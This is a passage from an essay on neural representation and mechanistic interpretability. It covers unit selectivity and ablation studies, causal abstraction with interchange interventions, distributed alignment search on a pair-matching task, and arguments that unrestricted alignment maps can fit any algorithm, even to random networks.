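Machine learning researchers have asked a similar question about trained networks. Some units in image classifiers respond mostly to one class, such as cats, and people often show these units as examples. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether such units matter more than units that are harder to interpret. They computed a selectivity index for each unit, (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. They then ablated units and measured how much the network's performance dropped.

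Selective units were no more important than less selective ones. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Selective units were also no more important in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs.

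The selectivity index doesn't measure how easily a unit can be named, so results based on it don't establish that nameable units are unimportant. Suppose a network computes XOR from three units, a, b and ab, with the two answers as its classes. The activation of a averages 0.5 for both answers, so its index is 0, although it has an obvious name. The conjunctive unit ab is active only when the answer is 0, so its index is 1. If the readout answers 1 whenever its sum is above 0.5, removing any one of the three units produces exactly one wrong answer in four. In this network, a unit's class selectivity doesn't indicate whether it matters or whether it is easy to describe. Morcos and colleagues themselves point out that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score.

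Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe two problems with ablation in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Other units may duplicate what the removed one did, and removing a unit can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. So they changed the training, adding a term to the error that rewarded or penalized selectivity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2 percent. On a harder set, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 percent. Increasing it lowered accuracy in every network. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to weighted sums of units, and found that it largely hadn't.

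Later work has qualified this. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units are important during the first rounds of training, even if a finished network can do without them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) studied neurons in language models that distinguish two senses of a word, such as "bank" for money and "bank" of a river. Removing them changed the outputs of small models three to five times as much as removing the same number of random neurons or neurons that did not distinguish the senses. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

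### When one unit hardly matters

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built conjunctive units into a language model. Each unit takes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, and computes either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). These units used a quarter of the parameters in certain layers, and the model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model of the same size.

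Even in this model, most units were hard to read. Each one combines A with B, but A and B are usually patterns spread over many activations, with no obvious name. Fewer than ten units in the model were clear cases of two-part logic. The clearest responded to frequent tokens, such as commas and "the", rather than to content words such as "Nintendo".

When Oskin removed that unit, the model's predictions changed by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1 percent in the probability of the next word. But the layer's whole output has a direction that separates function words from content words, and removing that direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random one. Oskin calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance" because many units carry the distinction, so removing any one of them has little effect. Harding's test of use would therefore give the wrong answer if it were applied to this unit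 alone.

The same units also behaved differently when Oskin trained small networks on parity, a task that needs them. Parity is XOR for more than two digits, so the network must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. When a network suddenly learned the task, the share of units doing two-part logic jumped from 0.6 to 47.5 percent. In the language model, by contrast, this logic weakened as training went on. So networks learn conjunctions when the task rewards them, and the lack of clear ones in the language model may be due more to the task of predicting text than to the nature of networks.

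Single removals can mislead for reasons other than spreading. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed neurons from a small model that reasons in writing before answering. The typical effect of one neuron was smaller than the rounding error, and rankings of neurons by importance didn't agree between two halves of the data. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. Removing a group usually made the predictions worse, even where the separate effects of its members added up to a slight improvement. Mishra attributes this to neurons cancelling each other, though the individual effects are so small that their sums may be unreliable.

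Groups of neurons can be quite specialized. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, estimated which 0.1 percent of neurons mattered most for each of 46 tasks in language and three kinds of reasoning. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from a different version of the problem (an interchange intervention). Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks of the same kind, compared with 2.5 percent on tasks of other kinds. This doesn't contradict Morcos and colleagues, because Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect, not by what the neurons respond to.

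A group of neurons that matters need not be unique, or even informative. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. One riddle had the answer "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, and could only be solved through the hero, Simba. Giving 12 neurons the activations they had on a question about the hero made the model answer "Simba", and in one model four neurons were enough. Across three models and various riddles, the full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

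In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent. But the neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with values from other questions changed almost nothing. So although the model depended on these neurons, there was no sign that they carried information about which city was right.

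### "a and b together"

One could object that conjunctive units pose no problem for the semantic view, because the unit ab stands for "a and b together", and this content is merely awkward to say.

For many units this is correct. Suppose a neuron in Kira's mice fires if the earlier walls were black and the black arm is on the left. Its firing carries information about that combination, the mouse might well use that information to turn left, and the firing would be wrong if the mouse misremembered white walls as black. The neuron would then meet all three of Harding's conditions. Some combinations have short names. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* counts the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons reported in the human hippocampus as a form of nonlinear mixed selectivity, because they respond to a combination of properties and not to each property alone.

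The awkwardness can also come from the experimenter's choice of variables. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* lists a rival to the idea of arbitrary mixing, on which neurons encode quantities that the task requires, such as the expected value of an action. The expected value of a gamble is the size of the prize times the chance of winning it. Someone who varied the prize and the chance would find a neuron that responds to their product, and might file it under "mixed" without noticing that it has a perfectly good name. Similarly, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found directions in an image classifier that were easier to interpret than its single units, with largely similar results for recordings from visual cortex. (Some units in language models respond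 to several unrelated features, which is a harder case.)

The objection works less well for the unit h, whose activation is 2 for a alone and 1 for a and b together. A readout for "a and not b" can compute h − a, so more activation in h is evidence that a is present and b is absent. A readout for "both" can compute 2a − h, so more activation in h is evidence against that answer. If content depends on how a system uses a state, h has a different content for each readout. We could instead say that h stands for its whole list of responses, though for a neuron in the monkeys' task that list would have 24 entries. The list is better than an invented name like "blick" because it at least allows for error, since the neuron might fire as it usually does for a flower when the picture was a car. But we can't use the list to predict how the neuron would respond to a fifth picture.

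Randomly connected units are harder still for the objector. Suppose a state represents whatever selection or learning favoured it for indicating. Then a unit with fixed random connections represents nothing, even after a readout has learned to use it, because learning changed only the readout. The unit's activation is still a step in producing the answer. A defender of the semantic view could reply that being used is enough for content, so the unit gains content when the readout is trained. The mechanistic view also cannot count the unit's state as computational until roughly then, because it requires the system to have a function.

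Rigotti and colleagues explain that a readout could learn so many tasks from the 237 prefrontal neurons because the neurons' responses have many dimensions. That explanation would be the same even if nobody could say what any of the neurons stood for. The objector may still be right that each neuron stands for something, however long the description.

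## A network that judges whether two pairs match

Psychologists use a task in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match. They match if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs. Two circles match two squares, and a circle with a star matches a square with a triangle, but two circles don't match a star with a triangle. This task is simpler than those that monkeys' neurons or language models perform, so researchers can write down a likely solution and then look for it inside a network.

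Researchers call the task hierarchical equality because it involves judging a relation between relations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, humans and chimpanzees can do it, pigeons have not shown that they can, and two-year-old children can do it only with some explicit help from symbols. Some cognitive scientists took this as a sign that the task needs a symbolic system, and expected neural networks to fail on new objects. But Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, found that ordinary networks can learn it, even when trained only to judge whether two objects are the same.

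### Three checks

Suppose there are only two kinds of object, 0 and 1, and call the four inputs A1 to A4. The natural algorithm uses three XNOR gates, each of which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

C is the answer, where 1 means "match". The intermediate variables B1 and B2 have obvious meanings. B1 means "the first two are the same", and B2 means "the last two are the same".

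A network that always answers correctly need not work this way. If there are only two kinds of object, 0 and 1, the pairs match exactly when the number of 1s is even. An algorithm that compared the first object with the third and the second with the fourth would therefore give the same answer on all 16 inputs, so we can't tell from the answers alone which algorithm a network uses.

### A network built by hand

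The unit that turns inputs of 0.7 and 0.2 into an activation of 0.5 belongs to a network that Geiger, Harding and Icard designed for this task. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of the first two units can be active, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, p = |x₁ − x₂|. The sum of the other two is q = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer uses these sums to compute ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit gives these four activations weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

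y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

An output of 0 means "match", and any positive output means "no match".

| Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Weighted sum | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
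| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | match |

The negative weights are essential. If the last two weights were +0.99, the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1 would give an output of 1.98, which would wrongly count as "no match".

No single unit in the first hidden layer carries B1. The first unit is at 0 for the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so we can't infer from a 0 whether the objects are the same. Nor can we infer it from a 0 in the second unit, which is at 0 for (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The two units carry B1 jointly, because the objects are the same exactly when both units are at 0. Each unit also has a content we can name, such as "the first number is larger than the second", but that content appears nowhere in the algorithm.

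The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to any variable of the algorithm. Its first unit is active only if the first pair differs and the second pair matches, and its second unit only if the first pair matches and the second pair differs. The network needs conjunctive units like these because a weighted sum can't compute XNOR, just as it can't compute XOR. The remaining two units pass on p and q.

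### Swapping activations between inputs

So far, we know only that the two units vary with B1. An interchange intervention tests whether they also have the effects that B1 has in the algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, but replaces the activations of some units with those they have on a second input, the source.

Suppose the base is 1, 0, 0, 0, where the pairs don't match, and the source is 1, 1, 0, 1, where the first two values are the same.

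1. In the algorithm, B1 is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. If we set it to 1 and leave B2 at its base value of 1, the answer changes to "match".
2. In the network, the first two hidden units are at 1 and 0 for the base, and both are at 0 for the source. If we set both to 0, then p = 0. Since q was already 0, the output falls from 0.01 to 0.
3. An output of 0 means "match", as the algorithm predicted.

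Other candidates for B1 fail this test. The third unit in the second hidden layer holds p, so it carries perfect information about whether the first two inputs are the same, and the output depends on it. But if we set only this unit to its source value of 0, the weighted sum rises to 1 and the answer is still "no match", because the difference between those inputs also affects the output through another unit, which we didn't change.

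The algorithm that compares the first object with the third fails even sooner. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 produce the same hidden activations, all zeros, but the first and third objects are the same only in the first input. So no hidden state could stand for "the first and third are the same".

If every such intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. With 16 inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for testing B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 for setting both at once from two sources. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) built a larger version for three shapes, with two numbers per shape. It has 81 inputs and 81³ = 531,441 combinations for setting both variables. They provide code that confirms that the network and algorithm agree.

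The general condition is:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The condition holds if both procedures always give the same result.

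Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues divide the step from network to algorithm into three operations. The first drops some variables, in this case the second hidden layer. The second merges variables, such as the two units for each pair. The third merges values, so that every positive difference counts as "different". These operations group states by what they do, and nobody has to decide first what the hidden units mean.

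### Looking for the algorithm in a trained network

Training rarely produces such a tidy layout. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained networks with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples of the task. Random lists of numbers represented the objects. The networks answered every question correctly on a test that used new lists.

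Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked for the algorithm using interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They balanced the two answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. In practice, researchers usually test a sample of these interventions.

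They first looked for groups of units that could play the roles of B1 and B2. The best groups in the first hidden layer scored 60 percent. The search tried only groups of neighbouring units, although the order of units in a layer is arbitrary and a layer of 16 units contains 12,870 different sets of eight. A different way of assigning units to variables scored 73 percent, so the search had missed better groupings. Some untested grouping might have done better still.

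Their own method, distributed alignment search, looks for directions instead of units. They explain the idea with a network that computes AND using two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, which are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is about 1.88 for the inputs (1, 1) and below 1.8 for every other input.

Neither unit alone carries the first input. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Changing only the first input from 0 to 1 should change the answer to "true". Giving h₁ its source value changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "false".

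The value of 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, however, always equals the first input. It is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. To change it to 1 without changing the value along the perpendicular direction, we have to move h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and h₂ from 0.94 to 1.28. The sum of the two units is then 1.88, and the network outputs "true". So the network has a state for the first input, but nobody would find it by looking at one unit at a time.

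In a layer of 16 units, a researcher can't work out the right rotation by eye. Distributed alignment search starts with some rotation, swaps a few of the rotated dimensions between inputs, rotates back and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement, as training adjusts weights. The network doesn't change. Researchers now use the method on language models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, applies it to pronouns and notes that the standard version requires the researcher to search by hand for the right number of dimensions.

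These are the accuracies for B1 and B2 together on the hierarchical equality task, in percent:

| Units in each layer | Dimensions for each variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 88 | 51 | 50 |
| 16 | 2 | 97 | 54 | 50 |
| 16 | 8 | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| 32 | 2 | 93 | 63 | 49 |
| 32 | 4 | 97 | 63 | 49 |
| 32 | 16 | 99 | 67 | 53 |
| Best group of neighbouring units | | 60 | 56 | 52 |
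| Unit grouping closest to the rotation | | 73 | 56 | 48 |

A rotation of the first hidden layer therefore reveals the algorithm almost perfectly, and even one dimension for each variable gives a score of 88 percent. The low scores in the later layers don't count against this, because the network may already have combined the two comparisons by then, as the hand-built network does in its second hidden layer.

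The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used to find the rotation. The rotation couldn't simply memorize those examples, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles and there were 640,000 examples. They also tried the method on untrained networks with random weights, which could only guess at the task. It couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, because a large random network contains many accidental patterns to choose from. So for networks as small as the trained ones, the high scores seem to depend on what the network learned, although *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a very different result on this task for maps more flexible than a rotation.

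### "The same", or just two objects?

A perfect score for B1 doesn't prove that the state stands for "the first two are the same". The state might instead record both objects, such as "circle, star", and a later layer might compare them. Swapping this record between inputs would affect the answer exactly as swapping a value of "same" or "different" would.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched the dimensions that carried the comparison of the first pair for a second rotation that would isolate the identity of the first object. The accuracy was 50 or 51 percent, no better than guessing. Those dimensions apparently encode the relation between the objects without encoding which objects they are.

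The same check gave a different result for BERT, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car, so "taxi" entails "car". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the inference. A simple algorithm for the task has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, this algorithm reached 100 percent accuracy. But within the dimensions for entailment, a second rotation found the identity of a word with up to 98 percent accuracy. The apparent representation of entailment was a "data structure" that held two words.

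In both networks, the state seems to have a content that anyone could name, but a researcher who stopped after the first perfect score would have named BERT's incorrectly. Interchange interventions show which differences between states affect the answer, and states with quite different contents can be alike in those respects.

They also don't single out one algorithm. An algorithm with B1 as its only intermediate variable, which leaves the rest of the computation to the final step, scored up to 99 percent in the equality network. This is expected because any system that computes B1 and B2 also fits a description that leaves out B2. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore treat a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the network implements it.

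Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to define implementation by such a match. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some suitable translation. A translation is a reversible redescription of the system, such as a rotation. They accept that this is a minimal notion and that many true claims of implementation explain very little. Part of their disagreement with Sun and Toneva is therefore about how much the word "implement" should require.

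### From computation to content

On this account, we identify the computation by its causal structure before asking what the intermediate states represent. The semantic view needs the reverse order. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and suggest that the intermediate states get their content from their role. If the last two inputs of the hand-built network stand for faces with one of two expressions, then the third and fourth hidden units together stand for "these faces have the same expression". If the inputs stood for arrows, the same two units would stand for "these arrows point the same way". The algorithm would be the same, much as in Egan's example of one circuit that serves both sight and hearing.

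The account depends on which translations we allow. A defender of the semantic view could therefore allow only those that correspond to meaningful operations on representations, an option that Geiger, Harding and Icard note. Content would then help determine which computation a system performs. But the rotation that revealed the algorithm in the trained network came from a search that used only the algorithm and the network's answers, so nobody had to know beforehand which states carried meaning.

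The vehicle of the content "these two are the same" is also more abstract than a voltage or a single unit. It is a pair of units in the hand-built network, and in the trained network it is a direction if one dimension is enough, or a region in a space of several dimensions. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this with Shea's proposal that content belongs to sets of points in activation space. The region is still a feature of the network, and we can tell for any input whether the activations fall inside it.

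Another of their examples is a circuit with two intermediate variables. D1 is 1 if the first pair is the same. D2 is computed directly from all four inputs and is 1 if the pairs match. The output copies D2. We can translate this circuit into the three-check algorithm by setting B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2), because comparing the final answer with the result for the first pair always gives the result for the second.

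But D1 has no effect on the output. To make the circuit behave as if B1 were 1, we have to hold D1 at 1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the vehicle of "the first two are the same" can't be a set of points here. We have to identify it through the operation that makes the circuit represent this content.

This stretches the idea of a vehicle considerably. A vehicle was supposed to be something in the circuit that carries a content while the circuit runs, but this operation is something an experimenter could do to the circuit. D1 carries the information, but the circuit never uses it. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that we might not want to explain this circuit's success by claiming that it represents sameness. They would still say that it implements the algorithm, since the translation lets us predict and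 control what it does. On that reading, a variable can be implemented even if no state plays the role we would expect from the variable's place in the algorithm.

### Applying the tests for representation

The trained network is a better candidate for representation than this circuit. Some dimensions of its first hidden layer vary with whether the first two objects are the same, so they pass Harding's test of information. They also pass the test of use, because swapping them changes the answer in the way we would expect if they represented "same" or "different". This is stronger evidence of use than an ablation could provide.

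It is harder to show that misrepresentation is possible. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of two smiling faces. If an experimenter forces B2 to 0, which means "different", both the variable and the network's answer will be wrong. But the trained network made no errors of its own in testing. For an error that no experimenter caused, they imagine a network that almost always follows the three-check algorithm but treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We would like to say that this network answers wrongly because it misrepresents the pair.

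However, the original algorithm fits the network better if we add an exception for that one pair. The network follows this revised algorithm perfectly, so its internal state is correct and there is no error. Strictly speaking, this is the algorithm the network implements on Geiger, Harding and Icard's account. To say that the network has made a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it describes the network less accurately.

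They suggest two reasons for doing so. First, a larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, moving the network towards the simpler algorithm over time. Second, the simpler algorithm might help us better predict what happens with new objects. Using the three-check algorithm, we would predict that a child who succeeds with shapes and faces will also succeed with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, we conclude that the internal state represented sameness only among some kinds of object.

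The hand-built network shows that these reasons don't always favour the simpler algorithm. Suppose its inputs can be any numbers, and we give it 0, 1, 0 and 0.004. Both pairs differ, so the right answer is "match". But p = 1 and q = 0.004, which gives 0.996 − 0.99 − 0.00396 ≈ 0.002. The output is positive, which means "no match".

The network has made a mistake if we describe it as checking for sameness. But the formula for its output also gives an exact rule: the network answers "match" unless one difference is more than 199 times as large as the other. This rule is about as short as the three checks, predicts more of the network's answers, and counts none of them as mistakes. Nothing corrects the network either, so neither of the two reasons supports calling the answer a mistake.

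Harding would still call the answer a mistake, because the task is to detect sameness, but this doesn't tell us which internal state is at fault. Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's translation, B2 means "same" only if the third and fourth hidden units are equal. They are at 0 and 0.004, so B2 correctly represents "different", and the mistake happens later. Under a translation that ignores very small differences, B2 wrongly represents "same". Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the suspect state and see whether the answer improves. If we replace 0.004 with 1, the answer becomes "match", but that result is consistent with both translations, because the replacement also removes the large difference in size that the later layers handle badly.

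Neuroscientists face a similar choice. Baker and colleagues suppose that objects that look like faces produce the same activity in a face-selective brain area as real faces do. The activity misrepresents these objects only if we assume that real faces are what matters to the animal. If we instead describe the area as detecting anything face-like, we find no error. *Representation in large language models* avoids the problem by not requiring that error be possible, and on that view the first two tests would count strongly in favour of the trained network's state.

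## Random networks that can be matched to any algorithm

An interchange intervention tests whether an algorithm correctly predicts what a network does after an experimenter changes its activations. How hard the test is to pass depends on how freely the experimenter may translate activations into the algorithm's variables. If any reversible translation is allowed, researchers can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't follow, and can even match random networks that can't do the task. Philosophers raised a similar problem decades earlier, when they argued that even a rock or a wall could count as running a program if its physical states could be matched freely to the program's states.

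### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple computer with a fixed set of states and a table of which state follows which. His argument relies on little more than labeling the object's states. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so if an automaton goes through the states A, B, A and C, we can give those labels to the rock's states at four successive moments. John Searle drew a similar conclusion about a wall. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, discuss a newer version, in which one changing voltage counts as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as a series of stock prices, depending on the labels. If labels are enough, we learn nothing about a system by being told that it implements an algorithm.

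Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementing a computation takes more than a sequence of labels. He describes a computer's state as a list of values, such as a carry and a digit, and requires a separate part of the system for each value. These parts must also affect one another as the computation demands, even in situations that never arise. For example, a different carry would have to have changed the next digit, and nothing in the labeled rock works this way.

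Causal abstraction lets researchers test this reply on a network, but it doesn't settle what counts as a part of the network. In the trained network that compared pairs of objects, the best match for the variable "the first two are the same" was a set of rotated dimensions rather than a group of units. If we accept rotated dimensions as parts, we need a reason to exclude stranger ones.

### A map with the answers built in

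Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if we refuse nothing, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem concerns the alignment map, the function that translates a network's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand in for the algorithm's variables. The map has to be reversible and to treat each layer separately, but it can be as complicated as we like. For any network that solves a task, and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention turn out as the algorithm predicts. The proof assumes that:

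- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that lead the network to give it;
- the network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer;
- the network already answers every input correctly.

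Every input produces a different pattern of activations, so the map can give each pattern its own number and set every new coordinate to that number. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the one assigned to "the first two are the same" determines whether they are.

Suppose input 1 is a circle, a star and two squares, and input 2 is two triangles, a moon and a cross. Neither is a match. An experimenter who moves one coordinate from input 2 to input 1 creates a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally.

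| Coordinate for the first pair | Other coordinates | Algorithm's answer | Activations the map assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no match | those that input 1 produces |
| 2 | 2 | no match | those that input 2 produces |
| 2 | 1 | match | unused ones that make the network answer "match" |
| 1 | 2 | match | unused ones that make the network answer "match" |

In the third row, the first pair comes from input 2 and the second pair from input 1. The shapes within each pair are identical, so the algorithm answers "match". The map must turn this mixed set of coordinates back into activations. Because the mixture never occurs naturally, we can choose activations that make the later layers answer "match". Infinitely many activations do this, so each mixture can have its own and the map stays reversible. The network then always gives the algorithm's answer, but only because we built that answer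 into the map.

The trick fails if a network discards information. For example, the hand-built network for the matching task gives the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 the same hidden activations. Trained networks seem to lose less. Sutter and colleagues gave 1.28 million random inputs to a network trained on the task and found no two with the same hidden activations. They also prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct.

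### Matching untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show how to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used reversible neural networks as alignment maps, trained them to raise interchange intervention accuracy, and measured that accuracy on new examples.

On the matching-pairs task, with networks of three 16-unit layers, the two comparisons were again easy to find with rotations in the first hidden layer but not in the third. With the flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so the comparisons no longer seemed to be located in particular layers. The best of five runs with the most complex map scored above 80 percent even in the first layer of an untrained network, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

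An untrained network doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that the network already solve the task, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result. The result is possible because the score counts only answers given after an intervention, when the map has already rewritten the network's activations. A network that gives useless answers by itself can still give the right ones if something else works them out and finds activations that produce them.

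Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but with flexible maps all four reached 100 percent interchange accuracy while their weights were still random. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before.

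In the largest model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. A map with eight layers worked almost perfectly throughout, although the model only began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy later. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This seems to suggest that rotations measure something real, an intuition Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they too may have been computing part of the answer.

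Geiger, Harding and Icard describe these results differently, writing that although the theorem guarantees that suitable translations exist, they "could not even be learned" with reversible networks of several layers. Accuracy on the language models sometimes stayed low for thousands of steps and then jumped, and for one of five other versions of the largest model, Sutter and colleagues found no good map even though the model had learned the task. But learning consistently failed for only one algorithm, a method for the matching task whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Even on the 1.28 million examples used to train the map, it never rose above 55 percent. With only 1,000 training examples, accuracy on those examples exceeded 99 percent, so the map could memorize a small training set but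 not the full one.

The map seems to have failed because the network pushes inputs together when the difference between them doesn't matter for the task. Among the raw inputs, the closest two that differed in one of the comparisons were about twice as far apart as the closest two that agreed on both. In the first hidden layer, the ratio was about 20 to 1. The first object's identity was apparently still present, but in differences too small for the map to use. So we can learn something about a network from a flexible map's failure, even where we can't from its success.

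### A network with a known algorithm

One could object that perhaps the trained networks really did contain every variable that the flexible maps found. To check this, we need a network whose algorithm we already know. Sutter and colleagues built some for a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if the middle pair is the same and so is at least one of the outer pairs. There are two natural ways to do this:

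- Check whether the first and middle pairs are both the same, check whether the middle and last pairs are both the same, and answer "yes" if either check succeeds.
- Check whether the middle pair is the same, check whether at least one outer pair is, and answer "yes" if both checks succeed.

They assigned the intermediate variables of one algorithm to particular units in the second hidden layer, then trained the network until swapping those units' values between inputs had the same effects as swapping the variables in the algorithm. A rotation could then show which algorithm they had used. In the network trained on the algorithm that checks the middle pair twice, that algorithm scored about 100 percent in the second layer and the other version scored about 75 percent. In a network trained on the other version, the correct algorithm again scored about 100 percent and the wrong one about 65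 percent. With flexible maps, the gap almost vanished in both networks.

Random networks that can be matched to any algorithm are the clearest sign that a readable label found through an unrestricted map is no evidence about the network. Suppose a researcher applies such a map to the layer of BERT that contains the unnameable unit. She finds a coordinate for "has a plural subject", and every intervention on it turns out as she predicted. If BERT keeps its inputs distinct, she could have had the same success with "has an even number of letters", as long as she wrote that variable into an algorithm that gives the same answers as BERT. She would have found the label whether or not the network used the property, so finding it should not change her view of whether it does. The layer may still contain a state that stands for plural subjects, but she hasn't identified it.

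### Tens of thousands of explanations

Even simple maps allow more than one explanation of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every part that might compute something by itself after they delete the rest.

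They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to read the units in each circuit as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations. A single unit often allows several readings, like the gate with three voltage bands. If its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on, it is an OR gate if we count 0.5 as "on" and an AND gate if we count it as "off". The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

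Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that could carry its variables. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and they counted 56 such formulas that might fit the network. They tested only two, but found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including more than one for each formula. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, exact agreement under interventions doesn't settle where in a network each variable of an algorithm is.

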